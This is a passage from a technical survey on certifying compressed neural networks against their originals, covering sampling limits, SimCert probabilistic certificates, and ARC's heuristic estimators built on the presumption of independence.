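The number of samples also limits what they can show about rare inputs. If $n$ independent test inputs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Chen and colleagues typically used 64 passages of 512 positions from each source, or 32,768 positions. Even if all of them had passed and neighboring positions were independent, this would only put the failure rate below about 1 in 11,000, and only for text from the same source.

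The size and effect of the errors depend on the text. In Qwen3-32B, the relative error grew faster in the later blocks on math problems than on web text, because the states were shorter and the updates were therefore larger relative to them. When Zhou and colleagues simply rounded Qwen3-8B to 3 bits, the model kept 58% of its accuracy above guessing on commonsense questions but only 23% on reasoning tasks, so the commonsense average alone would have understated the damage.

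The most serious gap concerns deliberately chosen inputs. An attacker who finds one failure in a billion inputs can use it every time, so its rarity under ordinary use offers little protection. However, a loose bound doesn't show that such an input exists.

### Certificates for most inputs

A probabilistic certificate allows a small share of inputs to fail. In *SimCert*, a compressed network $g$ passes with tolerance $\epsilon$ and share $\gamma$ if $|f(x) - g(x)| \le \epsilon$ on a part of the input region that has at least a fraction $\gamma$ of its volume. A related version concerns a box around one input and asks how large the box can be if a random point in it has to satisfy the tolerance with probability at least $\gamma$. (*SimCert* calls $\gamma$ a confidence level, but it is a share of inputs. There is no sampling error, because the certificate is a proof.)

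The method tracks the gap through the layers and produces two linear functions of the input, one always below the gap and one always above it. It then computes a lower bound on the probability that these functions stay within the tolerance. *SimCert* gives an example in which the input $x$ is uniform between $-1$ and 1, the lower function is $0.09x - 0.45$, the upper one is $0.03x + 0.40$, and the tolerance is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of each function, guarantees a probability of at least 0.139. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance and guarantees at least 0.236. Using the variance helps with compressed networks because the gap usually varies little.

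In this example we can calculate the probability directly. The upper function never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one falls below $-0.5$ only if $x$ is below about $-0.56$, so the tolerance holds with probability at least 0.78. With hundreds of input coordinates, this calculation is harder and the inequalities become useful, but the bounds they give can be very loose.

Probability enters only at the last step. The linear bounds must hold for every input in the box, so they still include any looseness that builds up through the layers. If the bounds are far apart at the output, an inequality about random inputs cannot narrow the gap.

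The certificate also depends on what "most inputs" means. In a box with 784 coordinates, one for each pixel of a handwritten digit, shrinking every side by 1% leaves only 0.04% of the volume. A certificate for 99.9% of the box could therefore cover only a thin layer near its surface. Real images also occupy a tiny part of the volume, so a uniform distribution is a poor model of the images that a camera produces, though it may be a reasonable model of sensor noise around one image. The certificate also does not protect against an attacker, who can look for inputs in the excluded share.

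### Estimates that presume independence

Another approach aims for a good estimate instead of a proof. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC proposed looking for a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess of the expression's value. Its central rule, the presumption of independence, is to treat two parts of the expression as unrelated unless it is given an argument that they are connected.

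*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. With no further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate for their sum is $20 \times 4.5 = 90$. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 90.5. After proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

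For layer errors, the natural presumption is that each block's update error is unrelated to the gap it joins. The dot products then average zero, and

$$\|\Delta_L\|^2 \approx \|\eta_1\|^2 + \cdots + \|\eta_L\|^2.$$

In measurements by Chen and colleagues, the formula was almost exactly right on average for the untrained Qwen3-32B. In the trained model, counteraction cancels about half of the sum over the first 48 blocks, so the formula would overestimate the gap there by about 40%. That overestimate is tiny compared with those of the worst-case bounds, and accounting for counteraction could correct it. But this test uses update errors measured while the models ran. A full estimator would have to work them out from the weights and a description of the inputs.

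Unlike a sound bound, an estimate can also be smaller than the true error. In the attention example from the last section, the true error was about 40% larger than the average with random matrices. In a looped model, treating the errors of different passes as unrelated would ignore that they all come from the same rounded weights.

Christiano and colleagues therefore ask that an estimator be unable to predict its own mistakes. If $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$ is the estimate of $Y$ given the arguments $\Pi$, and $\Pi'$ is a smaller set of those arguments, then they want

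$$\mathbb{G}\big(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi').$$

The current estimate should be the best guess of what the estimate will be after more arguments, so it should already include any predictable correction. If an argument proves that $Y$ lies between two limits, the estimate should also lie between them.

An estimator could satisfy the equation trivially by treating questions about its own output as a special case. So they also consider a stricter test, in which the errors must average to zero over a known collection of problems and must not correlate with certain simple predictors. They prove that computing such an estimator that is linear in the predictors is #P-hard even for the basic problem of estimating the average product of several correlated Gaussian variables. #P-hard means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions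 are easy to check. Approximate versions are feasible under some assumptions.

A good estimator could in principle predict a surrogate's average error, or the probability of a large error, without running the surrogate on any data. Its predictions would still depend on the arguments people supply. If a surrogate fails only when five features that look unrelated are active together, and no argument mentions their connection, the presumption of independence could lead the estimator to greatly underestimate the probability of that failure.
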